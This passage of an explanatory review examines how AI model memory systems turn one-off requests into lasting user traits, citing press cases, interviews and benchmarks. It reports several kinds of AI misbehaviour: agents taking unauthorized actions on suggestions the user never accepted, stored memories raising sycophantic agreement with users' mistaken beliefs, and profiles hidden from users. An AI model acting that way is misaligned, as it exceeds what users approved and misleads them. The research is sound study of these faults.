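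The summary also describes Willison as "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". It cites conversations about migration and wildlife spotting, along with pelican jokes and fictional pelicans. The jokes are weak evidence of birdwatching, but the wildlife spotting is relevant, and Willison doesn't deny the hobby, remarking only that he has other interests. He also says he uses Claude more than ChatGPT, so the summary drew on a minority of his conversations with assistants.

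Unlike a saved entry such as "User likes Nirvana", this summary included when the pelican conversations took place (between June and October 2024) and what kinds of conversation they were, so a later reader could judge whether the interest was current and how well the evidence supported it. Willison had feared that an occasional silly chat would have too much influence. After reading the summary, he thought the model had shown "quite good taste" in what it kept. His main complaint was that he couldn't control when ChatGPT used the summary.

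### The newer memory systems

None of these audits covers the system that OpenAI introduced in June 2026. OpenAI acknowledges that saved memories tended to become outdated and eventually inaccurate, and it designed the new system partly to correct this. The error rate may have fallen since the audits, though merging many chats may have introduced new errors.

Repeating the audits has become harder too. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* reports that by September 2026 ChatGPT showed a memory summary by default instead of individual entries, and that exported data no longer seemed to include the entries. Users can read the summary at any time, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, so they could still donate a copy. But researchers would have to work out which of perhaps hundreds of conversations led to each sentence.

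A donated summary might also be incomplete. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They gave fictional users unusual personal details so they could recognize when an assistant had retained something from an earlier chat. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the assistants had stored. An auditor who sees only the visible memory could therefore miss an overgeneralized belief that still affects an assistant's answers, or wrongly conclude that the assistant had forgotten the situation behind a request.

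## Cases reported by users, journalists and companies

Auditors can compare a memory entry with the conversation it came from, but usually only the user knows whether the entry is true. Users who report a mistake can explain what they asked for, why they asked and what the assistant got wrong.

Reports from users, journalists and companies are a poor guide to how often assistants mistake one-off requests for lasting preferences. Few people write articles about an assistant that remembered their preferences correctly, and many of those who write about assistants are journalists and programmers, who use them in unusual ways. Some published examples are also hypothetical, written by a company or reporter to illustrate a fault.

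### Requests that became interests

Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) describes a real case much like the Nirvana entry. The reporter recalls once asking ChatGPT for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, and ChatGPT has remembered ever since that the reporter doesn't care for them. This may well be correct, since the reporter offers it as an example of how memory works and doesn't complain about it. But someone cooking for a guest who hates lentils could have made the same request, so ChatGPT either guessed the reporter's taste correctly or overgeneralized from a single request.

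The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has complained of a similar problem in every assistant with memory. In a post quoted by the developer mdcramer, he wrote that a single question from two months earlier can keep coming up as "some kind of a deep interest of mine". That also sounds like an overgeneralized entry, but Karpathy gave neither the question nor the stored text. He would see the same behavior if his profile accurately recorded that he once asked about the topic and the model mentioned it too often.

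In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Josh Woodward (2026), the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, gave a hypothetical example of a mistake Gemini might make. It might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that the user loves golf, when the user is there only out of love for a son. Google evidently expects mistakes of this kind.

The golf example is an overgeneralized belief. It resembles correspondence bias more closely than most of the real cases do, because the son is enough to explain why the parent is at the golf course. The number of photos adds little evidence, because a parent who takes a child to golf every weekend will collect hundreds of them whether or not they like golf. The same is true of the number of cheap flights booked under an employer's price cap.

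Woodward suggests that the user correct Gemini by saying "I don't like golf". That should stop unwanted golf recommendations, but it could also prevent useful ones, such as a junior tournament nearby. An entry saying that the user goes to the golf course because of their son would be more accurate than one saying that the user likes or dislikes golf.

The TechRadar reviewer looked for casual remarks that Gemini had turned into lasting facts. He found that it generally avoided this, for example by distinguishing people who are thinking about learning a language from people who already speak it. However, the summary treated his experiments as interests, which was a real overgeneralization. He didn't report any bad answers as a result, though he thought the error could make later conversations irritating.

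In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) considers memory the most important advance in these tools. But Clubic's *ChatGPT, Gemini et Claude peuvent se mélanger les pinceaux* reports that he ran a fictional stock-market simulation to see how ChatGPT would react, and that six months later ChatGPT was still citing it as real in conversations unrelated to the stock market.

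Grush introduced the simulation, but ChatGPT later treated it as real. It therefore overgeneralized the belief, and it also used it in the wrong place. If Grush said at the time that it was only a test, ChatGPT dropped context he had given. Clubic doesn't report how he introduced it, so ChatGPT may never have been told. People who test assistants for a living also make far more pretend requests than most users do.

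### Other people's symptoms and tastes

*Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*, a May 2026 Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes a hypothetical parent who asks a chatbot about ADHD symptoms with a child in mind. Weeks later, the parent asks for advice on being more productive, and the chatbot tailors its suggestions to attention difficulties it assumes the parent has.

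In this hypothetical case, the assistant mistakes a fact about someone else for a fact about the parent. The error would be hard to notice, because advice for people with attention difficulties often looks like ordinary productivity advice. The parent might find the advice slightly off without ever learning why.

In *LLM enshittification mechanism #1*, Carrigan lists things that ChatGPT had stored about him, including that he was taking an ADHD supplement and that he had a son. He says that neither was true. He doesn't reproduce the conversations, so ChatGPT may have invented these details or taken them from a question about someone else. Another entry records that someone he knows enjoys a pumpkin spice latte. Carrigan thought this entry useless, but it does attribute the taste to the other person rather than to him.

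Google has seen this kind of confusion in its own tests. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, reports that Gemini sometimes attributed a family member's interests to the user. Shared household accounts and purchases for friends can both lead to this mistake. The admission is better evidence than an imagined case, though it comes without figures. Venkatachary illustrates this and other known problems with hypothetical users:

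| What the user did | What Gemini might do | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bought heavy-metal concert tickets as a birthday present for a brother | Suggest similar concerts nearby | Fact about someone else |
| Bought the first book in a series and returned it the next day | Recommend the second book | Outdated fact |
| Separated from a partner | Suggest a restaurant for their anniversary | Outdated fact |
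| Asked what socks to buy, with a marathon coming up | Consider only running socks | True fact in the wrong place |
| Asked for a trip to Australia, having shown a love of coffee shops | Plan the trip around coffee shops | True fact in the wrong place |

A receipt for the concert tickets shows the band and the price but probably does not mention the brother, so Gemini might misinterpret the purchase because it lacks the information it needs. Or the inbox might contain a message about the birthday that Gemini either failed to find or read but ignored. Only the last case would resemble correspondence bias.

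### True facts in the wrong answers

Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, had told a chatbot about his wife and three children. After he and his wife separated, he mentioned the separation so that the chatbot would leave her out of a trip he was planning. The chatbot then brought up the divorce in other conversations. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested the divorce might be stretching him thin. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it blamed the divorce. He told the chatbot to stop, but he says it "wouldn't let go of it".

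This case, from the report that Hindustan Times reprinted, really happened. The chatbot used a true fact in the wrong context. Correspondence bias is a poor description of the mistake, because the chatbot attributed the user's stress to an event in his life rather than to his character. It gave that event too much weight and overlooked other circumstances, such as the day at work he was complaining about. The profile may have been accurate, and the system may have retrieved the same entry too often.

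The divorce was sometimes relevant, since a separation can easily disrupt the schedule of a parent of three. Del Rosario told the reporter "It feels good to be seen," and he still likes it when the chatbot remembers that his children need car seats or that he has a lot to deal with.

He had less patience when the chatbot brought up his weight. He had mentioned that he was trying to lose some, and it reminded him of this when he asked for restaurants on a trip out of town. The goal was real, but he didn't intend to keep to his diet on that trip. A careful assistant might have asked about this, or offered a few lighter dishes without comment.

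The same report includes Mike Taylor, a technology consultant in New Jersey, who once told a chatbot that he was a British expat. The chatbot later recommended a bar for a "proper pint", although he prefers American dive bars. A stored entry saying that he is British would be correct. The model seems to have overgeneralized later, when it used his nationality to guess his taste in bars, so an audit of his stored entries would have found nothing wrong.

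Even a preference that the user states outright can make an answer worse. A columnist for Mint had told Gemini that she loved Darjeeling tea. When she later asked how to warm her freezing feet, Gemini told her to brew some and soak her feet in it. She deleted the preference from her settings. She later learned that some people do soak their feet in tea, but Gemini had apparently suggested it because she liked drinking it.

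### Asking an assistant to explain itself

Carrigan's main complaint was that when he asked GPT-5.2 about a draft of one book, it kept discussing another book he was writing. He was baffled at first and thought the model was making things up on a scale he hadn't seen in years. Then he realized he had discussed the other book with it a month earlier. This was another case of a model using true information in the wrong context.

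Carrigan suspected that the word "book" had caused the software to retrieve the earlier conversation. He showed GPT-5.2 his blog post and asked it to explain the error. Its answer matched his theory and described a retrieval system that had given old conversations more weight than the current one. This account is plausible but weak evidence, because a model normally has no access to how the software chose the material in its context, and Carrigan had just given it his own theory.

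Willison uploaded a photo of his dog to ChatGPT and asked for a pelican costume. ChatGPT added one, along with a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he hadn't requested. When he questioned it, ChatGPT said that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay before. The summary he later printed recorded that he was based there, which independently supports the second reason.

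The sign did no harm, and ChatGPT removed it when he asked. Memory caused him more trouble when he tested whether ChatGPT could work out where a photograph was taken. Earlier chats had already revealed that he was in Half Moon Bay, so he had to run the experiment again.

An Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the picture included a wedding ring, although the reporter was no longer married. An outdated memory entry could have caused this, but the image generator might also have added a ring even if the profile never mentioned marriage. Without the profile, there is no way to know whether memory was involved.

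### Mistakes that nobody notices

Most of these users noticed a mistake because something strange appeared in an answer, but *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a tool that left things out. Illingworth had told an AI tool to bring him only peer-reviewed research on AI and education. Much of the most useful work then began to appear as preprints (papers released before peer review) and reports from AI companies, which the tool excluded for months, as instructed. Colleagues kept emailing him papers that it should have found, and he assumed that he was just well connected.

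His rule was clear and he had written it himself, but it was outdated. A preference that an assistant inferred without being asked could be even harder to find. In a hypothetical case in the Hindustan Times reprint, someone mentions being stressed about money during an unrelated conversation. When the person asks for career advice weeks later, the chatbot treats that passing worry as a lasting priority and recommends better-paid jobs over ones that might suit the person more. The advice would sound sensible, so the user would have little reason to ask what had influenced it.

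Published cases therefore probably include too many bizarre errors and too few plausible ones. Clubic calls incidents like Grush's common but gives no count. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the Journal that memory definitely affects results but that "we don't really know how much".

Success stories have the same limitation. Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led personalization at OpenAI, told Axios that a nurse had recommended four vaccinations to her for an upcoming trip. ChatGPT suggested a fifth, based on lab results she had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed. The story shows how valuable memory can be, but Wadsworth Kaplan had an obvious reason to choose a good example.

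### Interviews with companion users

Interviews can cover both good and bad experiences, which press reports seldom do. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed eight users about memory in AI companions, chatbots that usually play a continuing character such as a friend or romantic partner. Most used them for companionship or role-play, though some also used general assistants. Each interview transcript covers roughly 19 to 37 minutes. From the transcripts, the researchers identified eight themes and later built a prompting procedure for companions.

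Some participants objected to companions turning specific experiences into fixed personality labels. One complained that a companion treated them as "introverted" in every situation, although they were sometimes outgoing. Another often confided in her companion, which concluded that she wanted a listener more than guidance. "I do not need him to be a listener," she told the researchers. A third said their companion still considered them very guarded even when they spoke openly.

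The "introverted" label may have been accurate on average but a poor guide to a particular evening. The participant complained that the companion applied it everywhere. The "listener" label is a different kind of mistake, because it is a belief about what the user wanted, based on what she often did. People confide for many reasons, including to get advice.

Guo and colleagues point out that these participants wanted companions to form narrower impressions that were easier to revise, not to stop forming impressions altogether. The participant who had been called introverted said that explicit corrections could help.

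Temporary states caused similar trouble. Two days after one participant had felt low, her companion asked if she was okay while she was happily singing karaoke. Another participant asked for something iced to cool down that day, and the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold drinks. This participant had stated both the wish and the reason, so the companion had the information it needed. But it was applying an old preference, and the complaint doesn't show that it inferred a trait from the new request. It may also have been playing a caring character, which could make it fuss more than an ordinary assistant.

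Lucy Osler, a philosophy lecturer at the University of Exeter, told the Journal that chatbots build a story about a user from stored facts and then repeat it as though it were true. A user who once felt anxious might come to see anxiety as part of who they are. "They can box you in," she said. The interviews show that some users dislike such labels, but not whether the labels change how users see themselves.

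When Microsoft first added memory to Bing, the team planned to let users see and edit their profiles, Mikhail Parakhin recalled in a remark quoted by Willison (2025). The team hid the profiles after users objected to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies". Parakhin thought people were "ridiculously sensitive". A handful of chats would rarely be enough to establish such a trait, although the objections don't prove that the descriptions were wrong, since people may also dislike accurate ones. Hiding the profiles made any mistakes harder for users to correct.

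The companion users also complained about too little memory. One had to provide the instructions and materials for an image twice. Guo and colleagues caution that this information came from earlier turns, so the example doesn't establish that memory failed between conversations. Others said that a companion felt real when it remembered things. One praised a character for asking whether the jasmine she had made last time had dried yet, because the question continued something they had done together.

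Guo and colleagues present the interviews as evidence about these participants, not about what companion users generally want. They have no record of how they recruited the participants or whether they paid them. The findings also depend on participants' memories of their companions, so they can't show whether the "introverted" label came from a stored entry, an old conversation or a new guess by the model.

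## Experiments on how situations are lost when profiles are written

In an experiment, researchers control the conversation, so they can trace where an entry went wrong. They put a condition or a reason into the conversation, let a memory system process it, and read what the system stored.

Most of these experiments use memory software that developers add to their own assistants, such as Mem0, Zep, MemOS and A-MEM, rather than the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers used synthetic conversations and made many of them difficult on purpose. The results are therefore better evidence of how entries go wrong than of how often they do for real users.

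### Conditions that disappear

If a memory entry records a behaviour but omits the condition under which it happens, an occasional act looks like a habit. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four open-source memory systems for this error. They had language models invent 100 rules, such as that a man called Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and embed each rule in a short essay of unrelated facts. After a system had processed the essay, GPT-5-mini used the entries the system retrieved to answer a question about one occasion, such as whether Sylas would draw a map just after meditating. The right answer is no, but the model can't infer that from an entry like "Sylas draws elaborate maps".

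In a harder version, each essay spread the rule over three sentences without using words such as "if", "unless" and "only when". People often reveal their circumstances this way, mentioning a deadline at one point and asking for something quick at another. All four systems over-compressed these essays, either altering the content or omitting the detail the question depended on.

In the published examples, the entries kept what a character does but lost the condition for doing it. Captain Aurelio recites a naval proverb only when someone offers him black tea. The entries described the proverb at length but left out the rule about the tea. Another character builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The entries included the automatons and a chart of his motivation but not the threshold.

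Amara's case looks similar but has a different cause. She writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. When the question described a holiday at a coastal resort, the system returned an entry saying that she writes them "only during certain visits to places", and the model answered "maybe". Garg and colleagues count this as a retrieval failure because the store as a whole contained enough information to recover the hometown condition. Better search could have fixed this error, but it could not have recovered the missing detail about Aurelio's tea.

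The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. A character called Pixel watches birds only from the kitchen windowsill, and the system stored that Pixel is often drawn to it. Garg and colleagues list this as a storage failure, although their own rules count a fact as stored if any trace of it is in the store. The case closely resembles Aurelio's, which they list as a summary failure. Their judging model and human graders disagreed on only 6 of 364 classifications, each time about which of two neighbouring steps had failed. The distinction matters little for Pixel and Aurelio, because the system lost the condition while writing in both cases.

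Retrieving more entries helped little when the summary had already lost the condition. A stronger language model inside the memory system didn't help either, and sometimes made the results worse. Storing each conversation word for word did best on the conditional rules, because no summary was written that could drop a condition, but it did worst on questions that required the software to find several scattered facts.

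Garg and colleagues chose arbitrary rules so that the answers could not be guessed from common sense. A memory system might be more likely to keep "because my daughter is ill" than "8 out of 10", since the illness obviously matters.

A single event can also become a general claim. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user whose friend took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The system stores that ibuprofen is effective for headaches and omits a warning about asthma. The paper also traces errors on LoCoMo, a standard set of long conversations, to the step where they began. The error began at writing in 97.7% of cases where a model answered a question that the conversation couldn't settle, and at retrieval in 63.8% of cases where it got an answerable question wrong.

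The 97.7% figure includes incomplete, outdated and invented entries, so it isn't a rate of overgeneralization. It also partly reflects the method, because the researchers assigned each error to the earliest step that failed.

### Suggestions that the user never accepted

An entry can also attribute the assistant's own idea to the user. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, describe an assistant that offers to decline all future cold sales pitches without checking with the user first. The user either agrees or changes the subject. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed, and otherwise ask.

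The researchers built 160 scenarios like this one, half about preferences and the rest about delegated tasks and working conventions. They placed the scenarios in histories of 18 sessions covering several months. An agent got credit for a pair of histories only if it acted in the one where the user had agreed and asked in the one where the user had not. Across four memory systems and four language models, the success rate ranged from 0% to 23%, below the 25% an agent would average by choosing at random between acting and asking.

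The models were small and inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and larger ones may do better. The memory systems were only part of the problem, because the same models succeeded on just 3% to 14% of pairs even when they had the full history. In 71% of their errors, they chose the wrong action although the evidence was available.

Chen and colleagues also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, and inspected what they stored. Of the suggestions that the user had ignored but the agents stored anyway, 86% to 100% were recorded as confirmed information or a fact about the user. An entry such as "User wants sales pitches declined" looks to any later reader like the user's own instruction.

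Losing information sometimes protected the user. When an agent using Alibaba's Qwen model had the full history, it was 44 percentage points more likely to act on an ignored suggestion than if the assistant had never made it. With Mem0 instead of the full history, the increase was 19 points, possibly because Mem0 had dropped some of the suggestions.

Requiring an explicit "yes" would create other errors, because it would miss implicit acceptance. In WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, users implicitly accepted 41.3% of the assistant's proposals and gave no response to 24.3%.

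These entries are closer to the error of storing someone else's taste as the user's, except that here the taste is the assistant's. Correspondence bias is a poor explanation for them because it starts from something the person did, and the user did nothing.

### Traits invented from three facts

Language models also make claims about users that have no basis in the conversation. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a fictional user, usually an occupation and one or two hobbies, then asked for something personal, such as a birthday gift, a dating profile or a description of the user's apartment. A model might describe a modern, minimalist apartment for a software engineer who went rock climbing and whose cat knocked over the coffee.

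Claude Opus 4.7 judged 143,616 claims from the responses. It accepted claims that restated the three facts or went one common-sense step beyond them, and rejected those that rested on a stereotype or had no basis. It rejected between 35% and 49% of each model's claims. A human annotator labelled 400 claims without seeing the judge's verdicts and made the same accept-or-reject decision on 95% of them.

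These claims come from answers rather than stored entries, and the tasks encouraged guessing. The judge rejected 27% of claims about gifts but 58% of claims about apartments, which nobody could describe from three such facts. When Sun and colleagues asked the models to list what they could infer and link each inference to its evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. "Incorrect" may be a narrower label than "unsupported", but the difference in rates is large enough to suggest that models can often distinguish guesses from facts when the task requires it.

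Sun and colleagues examined stored profiles directly in a small pilot. Over eight rounds of conversation with two fictional users, GPT-5.5's list of inferred attributes grew from about 18 to 125, while GPT-5.4-nano's stayed near 15. The growth is unsurprising because the prompt told the models to retain earlier attributes. But the researchers found no case in which a model withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it. GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after one user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

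### Corrections that compression leaves out

A memory system may store what the user said but not the reply that put it in context. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) studied this by generating conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief, either a plausible misconception about science or medicine or a principle that would excuse an immoral act. A model then answered a related question, given either the full conversation or only the entries a commercial memory system had extracted from it.

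The researchers measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. They took the questions that a model answered correctly without any context and counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer. GPT-5.2 switched much more often when it relied on memory, especially on the moral questions:

| What GPT-5.2 read | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
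| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Mem0 entries | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| MemOS entries | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Zep entries | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Mem0 reduced each moral conversation to an average of 1.3 entries and 47 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It seems to have kept little of what the assistant said. When the researchers replaced a supportive assistant with one that challenged the user's principle, the sycophancy rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0. When the user also admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%.

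A system that draws mostly on the user's messages could lose a situation in the same way. If the assistant asks "Are these records for you?" and the user replies "No", the reply can't be understood without the question.

Compression explains only part of the increase. Replacing the conversation with extracted memories multiplied the sycophancy rate by 2.38 on science questions and 1.55 on moral ones. The prompt that presents material to the model as memories also multiplied the rates, by 1.84 and 1.31 respectively. The moral results are hard to interpret because a model may take an entry about the user's principles as a request to answer in line with them, even if it would otherwise have judged the act differently.

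The same influence can be useful. When the user was right and the model was initially wrong, the stored memories led the model to the correct answer on 72% to 87% of moral questions and 38% to 43% of scientific ones.

### Preferences that hold in one context

Many preferences apply only to certain people, places or tasks, and an assistant has to learn both the preference and its scope. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built 756 interaction histories to test this in *CUPID*. In one, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, because of earlier disagreements, but to embrace computational methods when working with Dr. Park. The user reveals these preferences only through feedback on the assistant's drafts over several sessions, and the model must work out which preference applies to a new request.

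Each model received a score for precision, the share of its inferred preference that was correct, and for recall, the share of the true preference that it found. None of the ten models exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 49.1% and 64.6%. When it received only the sessions from the relevant context, its scores rose to 69.6% and 84.5%, so much of the difficulty was in deciding which past sessions mattered.

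Kim and colleagues examined 50 of the worst answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 took the preference from the wrong context in 86% of them. Llama 3.1 405B did so in 40%, and in another 50% it ignored the history and relied on the current request or common sense. Most models also did worse when a history included an opposite preference in another context. Following a preference was much easier than identifying it. When the researchers supplied the correct preference, nine of the ten models wrote responses that scored above 8.6 out of 10.

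Weaker models improved when they first summarized each session and then worked from the summaries, with Mistral 7B gaining 13 points, but reasoning models did slightly worse. The gains came mainly from finding more of the user's preferences. Precision remained low, so the summaries did little to help models work out where each preference applied.

All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may score much higher. The preferences were also unusually specific, which makes a perfect score hard to get. But Chen and colleagues found similar problems with 2026 models when a user accepted an arrangement only for certain situations. To get credit, an agent had to act in a situation the user had approved and ask in one the user had not. DeepSeek had the best success rate, 43% with the full history. Its best with a memory system was 38%.

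### Five explanations

Language models may have learned to favour dispositions over situations because people often do so in the writing that models are trained on. If so, a model should infer too much about a user even when its input includes the reason for a request. Repeating Jones and Harris's essay experiment with a language model as the reader would test this directly, but none of these experiments does that. Sun and colleagues cite research in which models kept making stereotyped inferences about users despite explicit information that contradicted them, but applying a group stereotype to someone is different from inferring something from their behaviour.

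The failures with full histories are compatible with this explanation, since the models had the relevant information and did not use it. But a model that mistakes Dr. Park's preference for Dr. Chen's may have mixed up two sessions. Sun and colleagues also found a low error rate when they asked for inferences with evidence, which suggests that the habit does not operate in every task.

A simpler explanation is an instruction to store only lasting facts, like OpenAI's policy for ChatGPT. Such a rule should affect dates and errands more than a lasting condition such as "only in her hometown". None of these experiments changes only this rule, so its effect remains unknown.

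Lossy compression is the explanation with the best experimental support. In MemFail, storing conversations word for word worked best for conditional rules, and Bensal and colleagues found much more sycophancy when a model read extracted entries instead of the conversation. But compression alone doesn't explain why the condition is lost and the behaviour is kept, since a system that cut words at random would sometimes do the opposite. Something else, such as an instruction to extract facts about a person, has to make the behaviour seem more important than the condition.

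Training may also reward assistants for seeming to know the user. Human raters might prefer answers that feel personal, and a model trained on their ratings could learn to confidently fill gaps in what it knows about the user. Sun and colleagues suggest that this training adds to the pressure that tasks such as recommendation letters already create, since a letter needs specific achievements even when the model knows none. However, they did not compare models before and after such training, and the large difference between the gift and apartment tasks shows only that the task matters.

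Some of these inferences may be reasonable. A model that has learned what most people mean by a request like the Nirvana one will often guess correctly. Sun and colleagues' judge rejected unsupported claims even when they matched the fictional user's full profile, so some of the rejected claims were true. Base rates help much less when the user has stated a reason. Once the user has said that the records are for a nephew, the assistant should no longer estimate the user's taste as if the records were for the user.

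These explanations can all be true at once. Compression could remove the mention of the nephew from an entry, and a later model could then make a reasonable inference from what was left.

### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could test the five explanations with pairs of conversations that differ in one sentence. For example, the user asks for records by bands like Nirvana in both conversations, but in one adds that the records are a birthday present for a nephew. The researchers would have a memory system write an entry for each conversation, then change one part of the setup at a time.

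| Change or measurement | Explanation it tests | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the system to store reasons and occasions too | Instructions to keep lasting facts | The entry now mentions the nephew |
| Remove the limit on the entry's length | Lossy compression | The entry now mentions the nephew |
| Compare a model before and after training on human ratings | Rewarded personalization | The trained version adds tastes more often |
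| Ask real users with no stated reason whether the entry is true | Reasonable inference | The entries are right about as often as the model estimated |
| Ask the model how likely the user is to like Nirvana, with the whole conversation in view | Attribution habit | The estimate stays too high although the model knows about the nephew |

The last measurement is the closest to the Castro experiment. Suppose that 15% of people like Nirvana and that a model puts the probability at 80% when the user gives no reason. Once the user mentions the nephew, the estimate should fall to about 15%, or slightly more if relatives tend to share tastes. A model that still answers 45% has noticed the situation but discounted too little, as Jones and Harris's readers did. (These figures are invented.)

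Even that result wouldn't show where the model learned the habit. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on two sets of text, one with fewer human explanations of behaviour. This is feasible for small models, though the results might not carry over to large ones.

The experiment should also include conversations in which the user does have a lasting preference. Otherwise, a system that never stored a preference would appear perfect.

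### Entries that keep their evidence

Suppose that on 3 March a user writes, "Boarding now, keep it short," and asks when a hotel's reception closes. A memory system might store "Prefers short answers." In April, the same user asks how fixed-rate mortgages work and gets three sentences. An entry that kept its evidence would have made this mistake less likely:

| | Bare entry | Entry with evidence, 3 March | Same entry, 14 April |
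|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Prefers short answers | Prefers short answers | Prefers short answers |
| Occasion | | Boarding a flight | Once while boarding, twice with no sign of hurry |
| Date | | 3 March | 3 March to 14 April |
| Evidence | | 1 request | 3 requests |
| Confidence | | 0.30 | 0.87 |

The confidence figures are calculated using Bayes' rule and some invented probabilities. The system starts with a probability of 0.30 that a user generally prefers short answers. Almost everyone wants a short answer while boarding a plane, so the first request leaves that probability unchanged. The calculation assumes that people who prefer short answers are four times as likely as others to ask for one when they aren't in a hurry. Two such requests raise the probability to 0.63 and then 0.87.

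Ha and colleagues' MemGuard stores part of this information and is designed to separate single occasions from lasting traits. It sorts each item as a stable fact, an event or a rule of behaviour, and gives it a timestamp. It keeps the three types in separate stores and prevents an item of one type from overwriting another. On HaluMem, a test of false information in memory systems, it achieved 89.5% accuracy at avoiding hallucinations, a gain of 28 points. The boarding request would ideally be stored as an event, but a language model does the sorting and could file it as a stable fact.

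Chen and colleagues' Grounding Layer records who proposed an arrangement, whether the user accepted it, where it applies and which messages support it. It also checks this record before the agent takes an important action. With the LangMem memory system, Qwen's success at distinguishing accepted from ignored suggestions rose from 21% to 51%, and its rate of unauthorized actions fell from 44% to 8%. Some of this improvement comes from the extra check. The record itself helped DeepSeek but made no significant difference for Qwen, compared with a version that had the same rules and access to the original dialogue but no record.

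Dates and repeated evidence are the basis of ChronoProfiler, which Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *To Memories and Beyond*. It goes through a user's history session by session and keeps a list of timestamps for each entry. It then calculates three numbers between 0 and 1:

support = 1 − e^(−number of mentions / τₛ)

duration = 1 − e^(−time from first to last mention / τ_d)

recency = e^(−time since last mention / τᵣ)

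The constants τₛ, τ_d and τᵣ determine how quickly each of the three numbers changes. ChronoProfiler combines the numbers into a stability score, giving more weight to whichever varies most across the user's entries. For example, if the constants had the invented values of 3 mentions, 90 days and 90 days, and the weights were equal, the preference for short answers would score 0.43 on 3 March and 0.67 on 14 April.

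It would also score 0.67 if the user had been boarding a plane all three times. The formula counts mentions and days but ignores the reasons for the requests, so a business traveller with an employer's price cap would gradually be recorded as having a very stable preference for cheap flights. A final step rescales each user's scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. If a new user's profile contained only two one-off requests from different days, the more recent one would score 1.

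Zhou and colleagues tested the method on real photo and video archives from seven people, who annotated them with their own feelings and preferences. The archives span more than six years and supplied 1,629 questions. They report that profiles with these scores substantially improved personalization. Archives this long should help a system recognize lasting habits, but seven people are too few to show how well the method works for users in general.

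Bensal and colleagues found that including the assistant's messages when extracting memories reduced sycophancy, as did summarizing the conversation instead of storing separate snippets. Either change could also preserve a situation that emerged through an exchange, such as when the user answered "No" to a question about the records.

In MemFail, longer entries helped when a system needed to preserve a condition, but they made it harder to find several separate preferences at once. A system might therefore use the short claim for searching and attach the evidence for the model to read after the entry is found.

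The confidence figure is also hard to get right, because a real system has no table of probabilities to consult. It could ask the language model to assess its own claims, and Sun and colleagues found that this works moderately well within a single model. In 9 of the 12 models, these assessments would correctly identify which of two responses had more unsupported claims over 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using them to compare different models is riskier. Qwen3-8B rated 13% of its own claims as unsupported, the lowest share of any model, but the independent judge rated 49% of them as unsupported, the highest share.

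## Experiments on applying a profile where it does not belong

A true memory entry can mislead an assistant in the same way as an overgeneralized one. Suppose a user enjoys jokes in everyday chats, and the profile records "User prefers a humorous tone." If the assistant later fills the user's loan application with jokes, it has treated a preference about everyday chats as a rule for everything it writes. Deleting the entry would keep jokes out of the loan application, but it would also make the everyday chats duller.

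Researchers study this step by giving a model a profile and a request, then checking which parts of the profile show up in the answer. They usually supply a ready-made profile, which separates errors in applying a profile from errors in writing one, such as dropping conditions when a memory system compresses information. As a result, most of these experiments can't show how a profile came to be wrong.

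### Jokes in a loan application

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) invented ten users and asked models to write formal messages on their behalf. Each profile contains about 152 statements. Five are preferences about the assistant's role, style and tone, markers such as emojis, and what to call the user. The rest are facts that a message might need. The benchmark has 39 combinations of recipient and task, such as explaining a tax discrepancy to a tax agent.

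In one item, the user asks a bank loan officer for a personal loan, and the profile lists a preference for a humorous tone. One model titled the application "Turning a Plot Twist into a Comeback" and addressed the officer as "Financial Wizard." The user may well like jokes, but this letter has to persuade a stranger to lend money.

Three of the researchers independently decided which preferences suited each message, and the team kept only the cases on which all three agreed. They then calculated two rates for each model:

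misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences followed / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences followed / all suitable preferences

Suppose the borrower's profile asks for jokes, bold text, emojis, a school newsletter format and the nickname "Rambo", and only the bold text suits a letter to a bank. A letter with bold text, jokes and emojis follows the one suitable preference and two of the four unsuitable ones, so its appropriate application rate is 100% and its misapplication rate is 50%.

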